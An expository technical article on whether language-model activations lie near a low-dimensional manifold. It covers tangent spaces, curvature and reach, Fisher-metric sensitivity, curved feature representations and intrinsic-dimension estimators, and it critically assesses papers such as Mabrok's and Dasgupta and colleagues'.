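# The Manifold Hypothesis for Language Model Activations: Paraphrases, Tangent Spaces and Local Perturbations

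## What it means for activations to lie near a manifold

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. It changes these vectors layer by layer, then uses the result to assign a probability to each possible next token. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector for a token at a given layer. In many recent models it has 4,096 coordinates.

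The manifold hypothesis for activations is that meaningful text produces activations only in a thin, curved part of this space, with far fewer than 4,096 independent directions of movement. Researchers often add that paraphrasing a sentence should move its vector only a short way, and only in certain directions. If true, the hypothesis would be useful for steering, which controls a model by changing its activations while it runs, because people who steer models would like to know which changes lead to vectors that some text could have produced.

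### From a text to one vector

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describes how a language model computes its activations. Each token starts with a vector from a fixed table, plus a term for its position in the text. Every layer then adds two corrections to the vector. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the feedforward step works on the token's own vector. The number of coordinates, called the ambient dimension and written d, stays the same at every layer. It is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the three models that Schulte and Rügamer (2026) examined in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*.

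A language model produces one vector per token at every layer, but comparing sentences requires one vector per sentence. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector, which in a model that reads from left to right is the only one that can depend on the whole text. Schulte and Rügamer use last-token pooling for that reason, as do Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) in *Invariant Features in Language Models*. The latter paper also compares the two methods at one early layer of four models. Swapping in part of a paraphrase's vector disturbed the model's output less with last-token pooling than with mean pooling, but so did swapping in part of the vector of a sentence with a different meaning, so neither method is clearly better.

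With last-token pooling, some of the distance between the vectors of two paraphrases may come from punctuation. For example, "What is the official language of France?" ends in a question mark, while a rewording that begins "Identify the language" ends in a full stop. Any statement about a sentence's vector applies to one layer and one pooling rule.

### Dimension, tangent and curvature on a circle

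A manifold is a curved set that, up close, looks like flat space of some fixed dimension. The Earth's surface is two-dimensional in this sense, and a circle is one-dimensional because a short enough piece of it is almost a straight line. The intrinsic dimension, written k, is the number of independent directions of movement within the set. It does not depend on the space that contains the set, so a circle has k = 1 both on a sheet of paper and in a space of 4,096 coordinates.

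On the circle of radius 1 around the origin, a single number, the angle z, fixes a position (cos z, sin z). At z = 0 the position is (1, 0), and its derivative with respect to z is (0, 1), which points straight up. The vertical vectors make up the tangent space at (1, 0), the flat space of directions in which a point can start moving along the circle. On a k-dimensional manifold in d-dimensional space, k numbers take the place of the angle. The derivatives of the position with respect to these numbers form a d-by-k matrix called the Jacobian, whose columns span the k-dimensional tangent space.

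A step of length t from (1, 0) along the tangent ends at (1, t). That point is √(1 + t²) from the origin, so it lies √(1 + t²) − 1 from the circle.

| Length of the tangent step | Distance from the circle | As a share of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.118 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.414 | 41% |

A small step of length t along the tangent to a unit circle ends about t²/2 from the circle, so a step ten times shorter ends about a hundred times closer. For a circle of radius R, the error is about t²/(2R). A step of 1 gives a large error on the unit circle but an error of only 0.005 on a circle of radius 100. The curvature of a circle is 1/R, and the tangent approximation is good only for steps that are small relative to the surface's radius of curvature. The distance between two activations is therefore not enough to determine whether the tangent space describes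 the move between them well.

Curvature also makes the straight-line distance between two points shorter than the distance along the surface. Opposite points of the unit circle are 2 apart in a straight line and about 3.14 apart along the circle. For nearby points, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard expansion: if r is the distance along the surface, the squared straight-line distance is about r² − κr⁴/12, where κ measures how strongly the surface bends in that direction (on the unit circle, κ = 1). Experimenters nearly always measure straight-line distance because they do not know the surface, so a neighbourhood of an activation means all the activations within a stated straight-line distance of it. If the surface folds back on itself, a neighbourhood can contain points that are far away along the surface.

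### Three claims about paraphrase

With these terms in hand, the conjecture separates into three claims.

- The surface claim: the activations of meaningful text lie near a manifold whose dimension k is much smaller than d.
- The short-move claim: a paraphrase moves the activation only a short way, so that it stays within a neighbourhood of the original.
- The tangent claim: the tangent space at an activation contains the allowable directions of variation, the ones that rewording or a slight change of meaning can produce.

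Dasgupta and colleagues give a formal version of all three. They write Φ(x) for the pooled vector of a text x at some layer and assume a semantic manifold M inside the d-dimensional space. Texts with a coherent meaning map to points near M, and arbitrary points of the space generally correspond to no meaningful text. For two paraphrases x₁ and x₂ they require

‖Φ(x₁) − Φ(x₂)‖ ≤ ε

for some small positive ε, while a text x₃ with a different meaning should occupy a separate region. The second half of the condition is needed because a model that sent every text to the same vector would satisfy the bound perfectly.

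Beyond the geometric claim, they propose that the tangent space splits approximately into semantic directions, along which the meaning changes, and nuisance directions, along which only the wording changes. A paraphrase adds a nuisance vector v to the activation z. If P is the projection onto the semantic directions, P(z + v) = Pz, so the projected vector is the same for every paraphrase. They write the split as a union of two sets of directions in the main text and as a direct sum in an appendix. The argument requires the direct sum, because a typical edit changes both wording and meaning and so moves the activation along a mixture of semantic and nuisance directions. Their experiments test whether real models show such a split, using sentences edited to keep or change the meaning.

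The formal version does not specify ε, and the same value can mean different things at different layers. Schulte and Rügamer found that the last-token vectors of their three models grow longer from layer to layer, and that distances between the vectors of different prompts grow with them. The same ε can therefore be large relative to these distances at an early layer and small at a late one. Measuring angles instead doesn't solve the problem, because typical angles differ between models. The average cosine similarity between vectors of unrelated prompts (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) was around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral but around 0.8 in Pythia. Two paraphrases with a cosine of 0.8 would be unusually close in Llama but no closer than the average pair of unrelated prompts in Pythia. The claim that paraphrases make only short moves is meaningful only relative to a baseline, such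 as the usual distance between unrelated sentences.

The claims can also fail separately. Activations might lie on a surface while paraphrases land far apart on it. Paraphrases might form tight clusters that each fill all 4,096 dimensions, in which case paraphrasing moves an activation only a short distance, but there is no lower-dimensional surface. Even if there is a surface and paraphrases stay close on it, the tangent claim fails when the surface bends noticeably over the distance ε.

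The tangent claim is also the most restrictive of the three. If k were 50 and d were 4,096, a random direction would have, on average, just over 1% of its squared length in the tangent space. Moving in almost any direction would lead off the manifold, to activations unlike any that ordinary text produces.

### How strong is the surface claim?

Researchers use "the manifold hypothesis" to mean different things. Mabrok states the most demanding version, in which each layer has a single smooth, compact, connected manifold, of dimension far below d, that contains every hidden state the model can produce there from any sequence of tokens. This is stricter than the informal conjecture because the activations must lie on the manifold, not just near it, and the sequences include gibberish as well as meaningful text. Mabrok also places the tokens' starting vectors on the layer-zero manifold, but concedes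 that statistical tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) reject a smooth manifold for those vectors. Mabrok's interest is in the later layers.

Bernas and colleagues assume only that some smooth manifold approximates the data in every sufficiently small semantic neighbourhood. They call this "deliberately weaker than a global manifold claim", but it is enough to let them use tangent spaces and curvature near a point. The tangent claim about paraphrase also requires only this local assumption. The assumption does not imply that a smooth path on the manifold connects the activations for a sentence about cats to those for a sentence about calculus.

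A still weaker version of the hypothesis allows the dimension to vary. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) considers too restrictive for images. It proposes several disconnected manifolds instead, and finds that estimates of dimension differ between classes of image. For language models, *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) proposes a stratified space, a union of pieces of different dimension that might correspond to different domains or concepts. These pieces may touch, and the tangent space can be undefined where they do. For example, if a wire pierces a sheet of paper, the tangent space is a line at most points of the wire and a plane at most points of the sheet, but no single flat space describes the possible directions of movement at the puncture.

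The weakest version is that a modest number of coordinates reproduces the activations well enough for some practical purpose. An analyst might find that 100 straight directions hold 95% of the variance and work with those. This does not establish anything about smoothness, curvature or tangents, and the number of directions can be far from the intrinsic dimension k. The curve (cos z, sin z, cos 2z, sin 2z, …, cos 50z, sin 50z) has intrinsic dimension 1, since the single number z determines each point on it. Yet points spread evenly along it have equal variance in 100 perpendicular directions, as would a 100-dimensional cloud with no structure. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the usual estimates of intrinsic dimension in neural networks do not recover the true dimension and seem to reflect how widely the variance spreads over linear directions.

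### Why the claim needs limits

Without further conditions, even the most demanding version is almost trivially true. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, and Berenfeld and Hoffmann (2019), in *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold*, note that infinitely many manifolds fit any such set. A model with a limited context length accepts only finitely many texts, so its activations at a given layer form a finite set. Mabrok's hypothesis, taken literally, then holds with k = 1 for every such model, including one with random weights. The curve would bend back and forth through thousands of dimensions to reach each point, and its tangent directions would have no connection with meaning.

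We can exclude such curves by limiting how large and how contorted the manifold may be. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013), which Dasgupta and colleagues cite as their inspiration, gives the standard conditions. The data must lie inside a ball of radius 1, and the manifold must have a given dimension k, volume at most V and reach at least τ. The fit is the mean squared distance from a random data point to the manifold, so individual points may lie further away as long as the average is small.

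The reach is the largest number τ such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. The unit circle has reach 1, because its centre, at distance 1, is equally near to all of the circle, and every point closer to the circle has a single nearest point on it. More generally, a sphere of radius r has reach r (*Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, 2020). The reach can be small because the manifold bends sharply or because two parts of it run close together. If the two straight strands of a hairpin lie 0.02 apart, its reach is at most 0.01, however gently it turns at its end. A lower bound on the reach therefore limits both how sharply the manifold can bend and how close separate parts of it can come.

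The reach τ also lets us extend the circle example to other manifolds. According to a formula by the mathematician Herbert Federer, which Fefferman and colleagues quote, a point b on the manifold is at most |b − a|²/(2τ) from the tangent space at a. On the unit circle, the distance equals this bound. If paraphrases stay within ε of each other on a surface of reach τ, the tangent space accounts for the move between them with an error of at most ε²/(2τ). The short-move claim therefore supports the tangent claim only when ε is well below τ, and checking this requires measuring both ε and τ.

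Fefferman and colleagues turned the conditions into a test. Given random samples and a tolerance for the mean squared distance, their algorithm returns one of two answers. The first is that some manifold fits the data within a constant multiple of the tolerance, with volume and reach also allowed to be somewhat worse than specified. The second is that no manifold fits the data under somewhat stricter limits. For some data both are true, and either answer is correct. The number of samples needed does not depend on the ambient dimension, which makes the result attractive for vectors with thousands of coordinates.

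The number of samples the test requires depends steeply on the intrinsic dimension k. One term is V/τᵏ, roughly the number of patches of width τ needed to cover the surface. With V = 1 and τ = 0.1, this is 100 for k = 2 and 10²⁰ for k = 20. The number of arithmetic operations grows exponentially in V/τᵏ. The theorem shows that the hypothesis is testable in principle, but nobody could run this test on a language model unless k were tiny, so empirical work has to use less conclusive methods that need less data and computation.

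Berenfeld and Hoffmann show why assumptions about the reach matter in a related problem, estimating how densely the data lie around a given point of an unknown manifold. If the reach may be arbitrarily small, every method has a worst-case error of at least half the range of possible densities, no matter how many samples it uses.

### From rotated digits to reworded sentences

The idea that harmless changes correspond to tangent directions predates language models and comes from image recognition. In the early 1990s, Simard, Le Cun and Denker's *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* treated a 16 by 16 pixel image of a handwritten digit as a point in a 256-dimensional space. Rotating the digit gradually moves the point along a curve, and the curve's direction at the original image is a tangent vector. They computed this vector by finite differences, rotating the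 image slightly, subtracting the original and dividing by the angle. They did this for seven transformations, including shifts, scaling and changes in line thickness, and measured the distance between two digits as the distance between their tangent planes. Earlier, Simard, Victorri and colleagues had used the same vectors to constrain how a trained function responds to such transformations.

On digits from US mail, picking the nearest stored example by this distance gave an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 5.9% for straight-line distance and 2.5% for human readers. The method is meant to work only locally, because a "6" rotated far enough becomes a "9".

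Manifold learning took shape as a field around 2000, when researchers took up the problem of finding an unknown surface from data alone. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) introduced Isomap, which links each data point to its near neighbours and estimates distance along the surface by the shortest route through the links. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding* (Roweis and Saul, 2000) instead described the linear structure around each point and fitted these local descriptions together. *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (de Silva and Tenenbaum) sorted the early algorithms into global ones, such as Isomap, and local ones, such as locally linear embedding. Mabrok's version of the surface claim and that of Bernas and colleagues disagree over much the same distinction.

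Text changes in discrete steps, so a paraphrase can't be made arbitrarily small the way a rotation of an image can. Schulte and Rügamer point out that because a vocabulary is finite, the possible prompts are countable. The activations at any layer therefore form at most a countable set of points, which has dimension zero under the usual mathematical definitions. The definition of a tangent direction in Fefferman and colleagues requires other points of the set at arbitrarily small distances. A finite set of activations has no such points, so it has no tangent directions.

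The hypothesis can still hold despite this, but only as a claim about particular scales. If 628 points are spaced evenly around the unit circle, neighbouring points are about 0.01 apart. A disc of radius 0.1 centred on one of them contains about 20 points, and a disc of radius 0.2 contains about 40. The count doubles with the radius, as expected for a one-dimensional set. Discs of radius 0.001 and 0.0005 each contain only the central point, as expected for a zero-dimensional set. The circle is therefore a good description of the points only at the larger scale. For activations, likewise, the manifold is an idealised surface that the points follow at scales larger than the gaps between them, so any statement of its dimension should specify the scale.

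Tangent directions then have to be estimated from finite differences, as they were for digits, but here we cannot shrink the step. Dasgupta and colleagues subtract the vector of an original sentence, the anchor, from the vector of its paraphrase and treat the result as an estimate of local motion, though it is strictly a chord. On the unit circle, a chord between two points 0.1 radians apart deviates from the tangent at either point by about 3 degrees, and a chord between points 1 radian apart deviates by about 29 degrees. With digits, one can cancel most of this error by rotating the image equally far to the left and to the right and taking the difference of the results. This doesn't work for paraphrases because a paraphrase has no opposite. Averaging over many paraphrases may not help either, since every chord from a given point on a circle points inward from the tangent.

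The network is mostly a smooth function of the vectors that enter its first layer, so one can shift those vectors by any amount and compute a true derivative, the Jacobian. Dasgupta and colleagues use this to interpret their differences as an approximation to the Jacobian's effect. But a slightly shifted input vector does not represent any word, and a paraphrase often has a different number of tokens from its anchor, in which case it does not correspond to any simple small change in the input. The Jacobian therefore describes how the model responds to small disturbances, but does not show which activations text can produce.

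Each paraphrase of an anchor contributes one difference vector, so the vectors from 20 paraphrases span at most 20 dimensions. If the surface has more dimensions than that, the vectors miss part of its tangent space, no matter how the paraphrases are worded.

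## Theory: what follows if the manifold is smooth

The tangent space at an activation contains the directions in which text can move it, but doesn't measure how much a move in each direction affects the model. Mabrok provides such a measure, assuming the strictest version of the surface claim, that one smooth manifold contains every activation at a given layer. Most of the theory concerns the final layer.

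### Coordinates and tangent vectors

Mabrok calls the k numbers that specify a position near a given activation "semantic coordinates", and suggests that for emotional text they might measure how positive, excited and specific the text is. Smoothness guarantees that coordinates exist, but not that they have these meanings, because any smooth and reversible change of coordinates gives an equally valid set.

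Mabrok also calls every vector in the tangent space a semantic tangent vector and defines it as an infinitesimal change in meaning. This definition excludes the nuisance directions of Dasgupta and colleagues, along which only the wording changes, because any paraphrase that moves an activation along the manifold would count as a change in meaning. The mathematics does not depend on the label "semantic" and still works if some tangent directions represent changes in wording.

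### Measuring a step by its effect on predictions

At the final layer, the model uses the activation h to compute a score, or logit, for each token t in its vocabulary:

ℓₜ = wₜ·h + bₜ

Here wₜ is a vector of d learned numbers and bₜ is a learned constant. The vectors wₜ form the rows of a matrix W. The probability pₜ that t comes next is exp(ℓₜ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, a formula known as the softmax.

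Mabrok measures small steps with the Fisher information metric, a standard tool from statistics. It assigns a step a length according to how much the step changes a probability distribution. To derive it, note that the logarithm of pₜ is ℓₜ minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. The gradient of this with respect to h is wₜ − w̄, where w̄ is the average of the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The metric is the weighted average of each gradient times its own transpose:

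G(h) = Σₜ pₜ (wₜ − w̄)(wₜ − w̄)ᵀ = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where p is the vector of probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with these probabilities on its diagonal.

The squared Fisher length of a small step δ is δᵀGδ, which equals the variance of the logit changes wₜ·δ over tokens drawn with the model's own probabilities. A step that raises every logit by the same amount has zero length because it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Half the squared length approximates the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the step. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another.

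With only two tokens, of probability p and 1 − p, the squared length is

p(1 − p) × ((w₁ − w₂)·δ)²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The same step is therefore about 5 times as long at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99, or about 25 times in squared distance. For example, raising the first logit by 0.1 relative to the second moves p from 0.5 to about 0.525, but from 0.99 only to about 0.991.

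The direction of the step matters even more. A step at right angles to w₁ − w₂ doesn't change the predictions, so in a two-token model with 4,096 coordinates, 4,095 independent directions have no effect. Two tangent vectors of equal ordinary length can therefore have very different effects on the predictions.

Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, but directions still differ greatly in how much they affect the output. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the metric to earlier layers, using the Jacobian of the remaining layers to convert a step at an early layer into the resulting step at the final one. The paper computes the metric exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates. The median effective rank, a rough count of the directions that matter, ranged from about 15 to 130 depending on the layer (2% to 17% of 768). For steps of equal length,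 the most sensitive direction had about ten million times the effect of the least sensitive one, measured by KL divergence.

The approximation works well for small steps. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared predicted and measured KL divergence in 99 cases across 11 models. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224.

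If the output is sensitive to only a few directions, that is not evidence that the manifold is low-dimensional. Sensitivity describes how much the output changes when the activation is perturbed, and the manifold describes which activations text produces. The output could depend strongly on a direction in which text never moves the activation, and text could move the activation a long way in a direction that doesn't affect the output.

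### What the Fisher metric changes for paraphrases

Picozzi raises a problem for any claim about ordinary distances between activations. If we multiply all the activations at one layer by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the next step of the computation, the model makes the same predictions for every text, but the distances and angles between activations change. Fisher distances stay the same because they depend only on the predictions.

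An invertible matrix maps a k-dimensional manifold to another k-dimensional manifold and tangent spaces to tangent spaces, so of the three claims about paraphrase, the surface claim and the tangent claim still hold. The short-move claim might not, because a matrix that stretches the directions in which wording varies could place paraphrases far apart without changing anything the model does.

Fisher distance does not measure meaning either. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" have different meanings, but a model may give "Paris" nearly all the probability after both. Mabrok acknowledges that the metric collapses when the model is very confident, so activations with different meanings can be almost no distance apart. Mabrok proposes adding a small multiple of the ordinary metric, but this makes distances depend on the choice of coordinates again.

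*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even at the final layer, points on the straight line between two activations need not represent a blend of the two texts. At the midpoint, each logit is the average of its two endpoint values, so each probability is proportional to the geometric mean of the two original probabilities. Suppose one text gives "Paris" 90%, "Berlin" 0.1% and "the" 9.9%, and another text swaps the two cities. At the midpoint, "the" has a probability of about 62% and each city about 19%. Park and colleagues observed this pattern in a real model, where tokens that suited both texts gained probability and the city names lost it. An even mixture of the two distributions lies on a different path, generally curved in activation space.

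### Dividing the manifold among tokens

Mabrok also divides the final-layer manifold into one region per token, containing the activations for which that token has the highest logit. Mabrok calls these Voronoi regions. A Voronoi region is usually the set of points closest to a given site, so the name is strictly accurate here only when the constants bₜ are zero and all the token vectors have equal length.

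The margin of an activation is the difference between its highest and second-highest logits. At a margin of 0.5, the top token is about 1.65 times as likely as the second most likely token. At a margin of 0, the activation lies on a boundary between regions. For a threshold ε, the expressibility gap is the share of the manifold's volume where the margin is below ε. Mabrok interprets it as the part of the manifold that no single token expresses confidently.

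One of Mabrok's two main theorems bounds how well single tokens can stand in for activations. Suppose every token has a vector on the manifold, and we replace each activation with the nearest of these. If activations occur everywhere on the manifold with at least some minimum density, the average squared distance D between an activation and its replacement satisfies

D ≥ C × (V/N)^(2/k)

where V is the manifold's volume, N is the number of tokens, and C does not depend on N. The reason is that N regions share the volume V, so a typical region has volume V/N. A k-dimensional region of that volume is roughly (V/N)^(1/k) wide, and squared distances grow with the square of the width.

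The bound falls very slowly as the vocabulary grows. In Mabrok's example, k = 50, and halving the bound requires 2²⁵, or about 33 million, times as many tokens. At k = 14, which is close to Mabrok's estimates for the final layers of real models, the factor is 128.

The theorem holds for any k-dimensional set of this kind, curved or flat, but it concerns only one token at a time. A text contains many tokens, and together they exactly determine each activation the model produces from that text. The theorem therefore does not establish Mabrok's broader conclusion that language is "a lossy compression of a continuous conceptual space".

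The other theorem is that the expressibility gap is proportional to ε when ε is small. The boundaries between regions have dimension k − 1, like lines on a sheet of paper. If the margin grows at a rate λ with distance from a boundary, the points with a margin below ε form a strip that extends ε/λ on each side. The strip's volume is roughly its width times the area of the boundary, so doubling ε doubles the volume. Mabrok's formula for the constant of proportionality assumes λ is the same everywhere and counts only one side of the boundary. These simplifications change the constant, but the gap is still proportional to ε.

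### Testing the linear law

Mabrok tested the law on six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The test used passages from Wikipedia and about 1,800 activations per layer. For a range of thresholds ε, Mabrok calculated the share of token positions with a margin below ε and plotted this share against ε on logarithmic scales. A linear law would give a slope of 1. The measured slopes ran from 0.87 to 1.12, and a straight line fitted each set of points closely (R² above 0.985).

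This agrees with the theorem but is little evidence for a low-dimensional manifold. For any margins whose probability density is continuous and has a positive value f(0) at zero, the share below a small ε is about f(0) × ε. Activations spread evenly in every direction across all d dimensions have this property too. If they follow a bell curve in each coordinate, so does the difference between any two logits. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that difference is within 0.01 of zero 0.80% of the time and within 0.1 7.97% of the time, a log-log slope of 0.999.

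The theorem implies the same thing. A boundary always has one dimension fewer than the manifold it divides, so the predicted slope is 1 whether k is 20 or 4,096.

A bell curve reproduces most of the distribution of margins that Mabrok reports for GPT-2, the smallest model. The second row of the table shows absolute values from a bell curve centred on zero, scaled to have the same median as the measured margins.

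| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins in GPT-2 | 0.041 | 0.228 | 0.487 | 0.856 | 1.484 |
| Bell curve without signs | 0.045 | 0.230 | 0.487 | 0.831 | 1.415 |

Mabrok also uses the slopes to compare models, and takes OPT-1.3B's lower slope (0.873, against 1.117 for GPT-2) as a sign that its vocabulary divides the manifold more efficiently. This is a mistake, because the slope on logarithmic scales is the exponent of the law. The theorem connects the area of the boundaries to the law's constant, which determines the height of the line.

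Between 40% and 51% of token positions had a margin below 0.5, so near-ties were common. The slope was also not well above 1. It would have been if training kept activations away from near-ties, because the density of margins would then drop towards zero at the boundaries. A paraphrase can therefore change a model's most likely next token while barely moving the activation, so a changed answer is poor evidence that the activation moved far.

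### Why a continuous feature might form a curve

Mabrok assumes that a manifold exists and works out the consequences. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) instead tries to explain why individual features appear as curves and surfaces. A feature is a property of a text, such as the year or colour it mentions, and the paper defines it as the set of values that property can take, with a distance between each pair. Years form a line segment, while days of the year form a circle, since 31 December is next to 1 January.

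In one model, an activation is a sum of contributions, one from each feature present in the text. Each contribution is a strength multiplied by a vector of length 1 that depends on the feature's value. If different values have different vectors, the vector changes continuously with the value, and the set of values is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), then the vectors form a shape with the same topology as the values. The shape is a curve for years, a loop for dates of the year, and separate points for a feature with a few separate values.

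This conclusion adds little to the assumption. The theory is more informative about how the curve bends and what distances along it mean.

A segment or a short arc is enough to store a year, but the curves in real models bend through more dimensions. Modell and colleagues suggest that this bending makes more information available to later layers, which start by taking weighted sums of coordinates. A weighted sum can be high for the 1960s and low for the decades on either side only if the curve bends, because on a straight segment every weighted sum rises or falls steadily with the year. In their construction, a curve needs p + 2 dimensions to make every polynomial of the year up to degree p available as a weighted sum.

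For distance, they assume that when two values are close together, the cosine similarity of their vectors is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance s² between the values. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart in a straight line. Since g(0) = 1, the cosine similarity for small s is about 1 + g′(0)s², and the straight-line distance is therefore about

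√(−2g′(0)) × s

Adding up many such short steps shows that any path along the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching path through the feature's values. On the unit circle, for example, the cosine similarity is cos s, which is about 1 − s²/2 for small s. Then g′(0) = −1/2 and the factor is 1, as it should be, because an angle in radians equals the length of its arc.

The approximation only has to hold for nearby values. Cosine similarity between distant points can be misleading, but the length of a path made of short steps still gives the distance between values, up to a constant factor.

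### How well the theory fits real curves

Modell and colleagues checked the theory on three examples. For colours and calendar dates, they used vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. For the years 1900 to 1999, they used the year-related part of layer 7 activations in GPT-2 Small. They isolated this part with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break each activation down into a few learned directions. They estimated distances along each curve with Isomap's shortest-route method.

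The years lay along the curve in almost the correct order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. However, recent years were further apart than the theory predicted from a uniform timeline. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation between predicted and measured distances to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. For dates, the correlation was 0.97 without rescaling. The paper describes the match for colours as only weakly plausible.

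There is strong evidence that the years are in order, but the evidence about the distances between them is weaker, because the authors chose the logarithmic scale after the uniform one had failed, and any smooth curve has some scale on which distances match perfectly. Dates are a better test because the calendar fixed the distances in advance. However, for colours and dates, the distances fitted only after they reduced the vectors to a few dimensions, and the discarded dimensions also contained clear structure. The curves may therefore be projections of more complicated shapes.

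Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain such curves by the statistics of text rather than by their usefulness to later layers. They start from the observation that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. For word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector, they prove that this pattern leads to vectors of the form

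(a₁ cos z, a₁ sin z, a₂ cos 2z, a₂ sin 2z, …)

where z is the time of year as an angle. For a typical pattern in which co-occurrence decays exponentially with the time between months, the amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on shrink, so the first two coordinates show a circle and the others add ripples. Years, which do not repeat, give an open curve with ripples.

The circle remained even when the researchers removed the data on how often months appear together, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal. Similar shapes appeared in large language models, although the proofs don't cover these models. The theory also doesn't account for context, such as whether "May" is a month or a verb.

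The two explanations are compatible, since a model may use a shape it acquired from the statistics of its training text. But if those statistics alone can make a curve bend, the bend is not evidence that the model needs the curvature.

Neither explanation directly concerns whole sentences, but the additive picture suggests a link. If a sentence mentions a date and a colour, and both can vary, the sum of their contributions traces out a two-dimensional surface whose tangent space combines the directions of the two curves. If the level of formality were another such feature, rewording a sentence more formally would move the activation along the formality curve and leave the rest of the sum unchanged, which is what Dasgupta and colleagues mean by a nuisance direction. Texts with different numbers of features would then lie on pieces of different dimension, as in a stratified space, rather than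 on Mabrok's single manifold.

### Curves and the view of features as directions

Many methods for interpreting and steering language models assume that each feature is a single direction, and that an activation contains more of the feature the further it extends in that direction. In the theory of Modell and colleagues, this is the special case where the feature's vector is constant and only its strength varies. This assumption suits features that are either present or absent, such as a reference to the Golden Gate Bridge.

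In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of this view, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. They count curved features, such as circles for days and months and spirals for numbers, as counterexamples to the strong version. They add that the weak version, which curved features don't contradict, is hard to refute because finding a direction for one feature in one model implies little about other features or models.

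Modell (2026) argues in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* that linear methods can still recover information from a curved feature, because the shape of the curve determines which quantities a weighted sum of coordinates can recover. In Llama-2-7B activations for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, weighted sums could approximately separate the decades as well as indicate the release year. Moving activations along the fitted curve also changed the years the model gave.

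On a curved manifold, the same direction can't be used everywhere to change the feature's value. If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August. A vector that turns January into February would therefore push July back towards June. A direction found from examples in one part of the circle describes the feature only locally, as a tangent describes a curve.

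## Measurements on ordinary text: dimension and smoothness

To test the claim that activations lie on a surface, researchers run a model on ordinary text such as Wikipedia articles, collect the activations at one layer, and estimate their intrinsic dimension from the distances between them. The estimates are usually low, but they depend heavily on how researchers sample the text and on the size of the neighborhood they use around each point. A low estimate also doesn't show that the activations form a smooth surface, which requires a different test.

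### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

On a k-dimensional surface with evenly spread points, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to rᵏ. The TwoNN estimator, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this fact to estimate k from only two distances per point, r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest.

Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A smaller ball of radius r₂/x holds a share 1/xᵏ of the volume, so the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds x with probability 1/xᵏ. The natural logarithm of μ then has a mean of 1/k. With N points, the estimate is

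k = N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N)

If the mean log ratio is 0.1, the estimated dimension is 10, and the second neighbour is typically about 10% further away than the first. At a dimension of 1,000, it is only about 0.1% further away. In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance.

Two related estimators use more neighbours. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) takes the distance to a chosen neighbour, such as the 20th, averages the logarithm of its ratio to each of the 19 shorter distances, and inverts the average. Gride compares the distances to two neighbours, one with twice the rank of the other, such as the 32nd and 64th. Researchers can choose the scale by choosing the ranks. All three estimators assume that the density of points is roughly constant within the neighbourhood.

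TwoNN's systematic errors are larger than its random error. With 1,800 independent ratios, its standard error is only about 2% of the estimate.

### How the estimates change from layer to layer

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) trace this line of work to Ansuini and colleagues (2019), who applied TwoNN to image networks. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell towards the output, and networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to do better on new data. Valeriani and colleagues (2023) found a similar rise and fall in large transformers for proteins and images. In transformer language models, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a sharp rise at intermediate layers followed by a collapse near the output. They interpreted the peak as a phase in which the model combines abstract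 linguistic information.

Mabrok applied TwoNN and MLE to about 1,800 activations per layer in the six models used to test the linear law, and found the same pattern. The TwoNN estimate peaked at 19 to 22 in the middle layers of every model, which is 1% to 3% of the ambient dimension. The peak barely changed between models, although their ambient dimensions ranged from 768 to 2,048.

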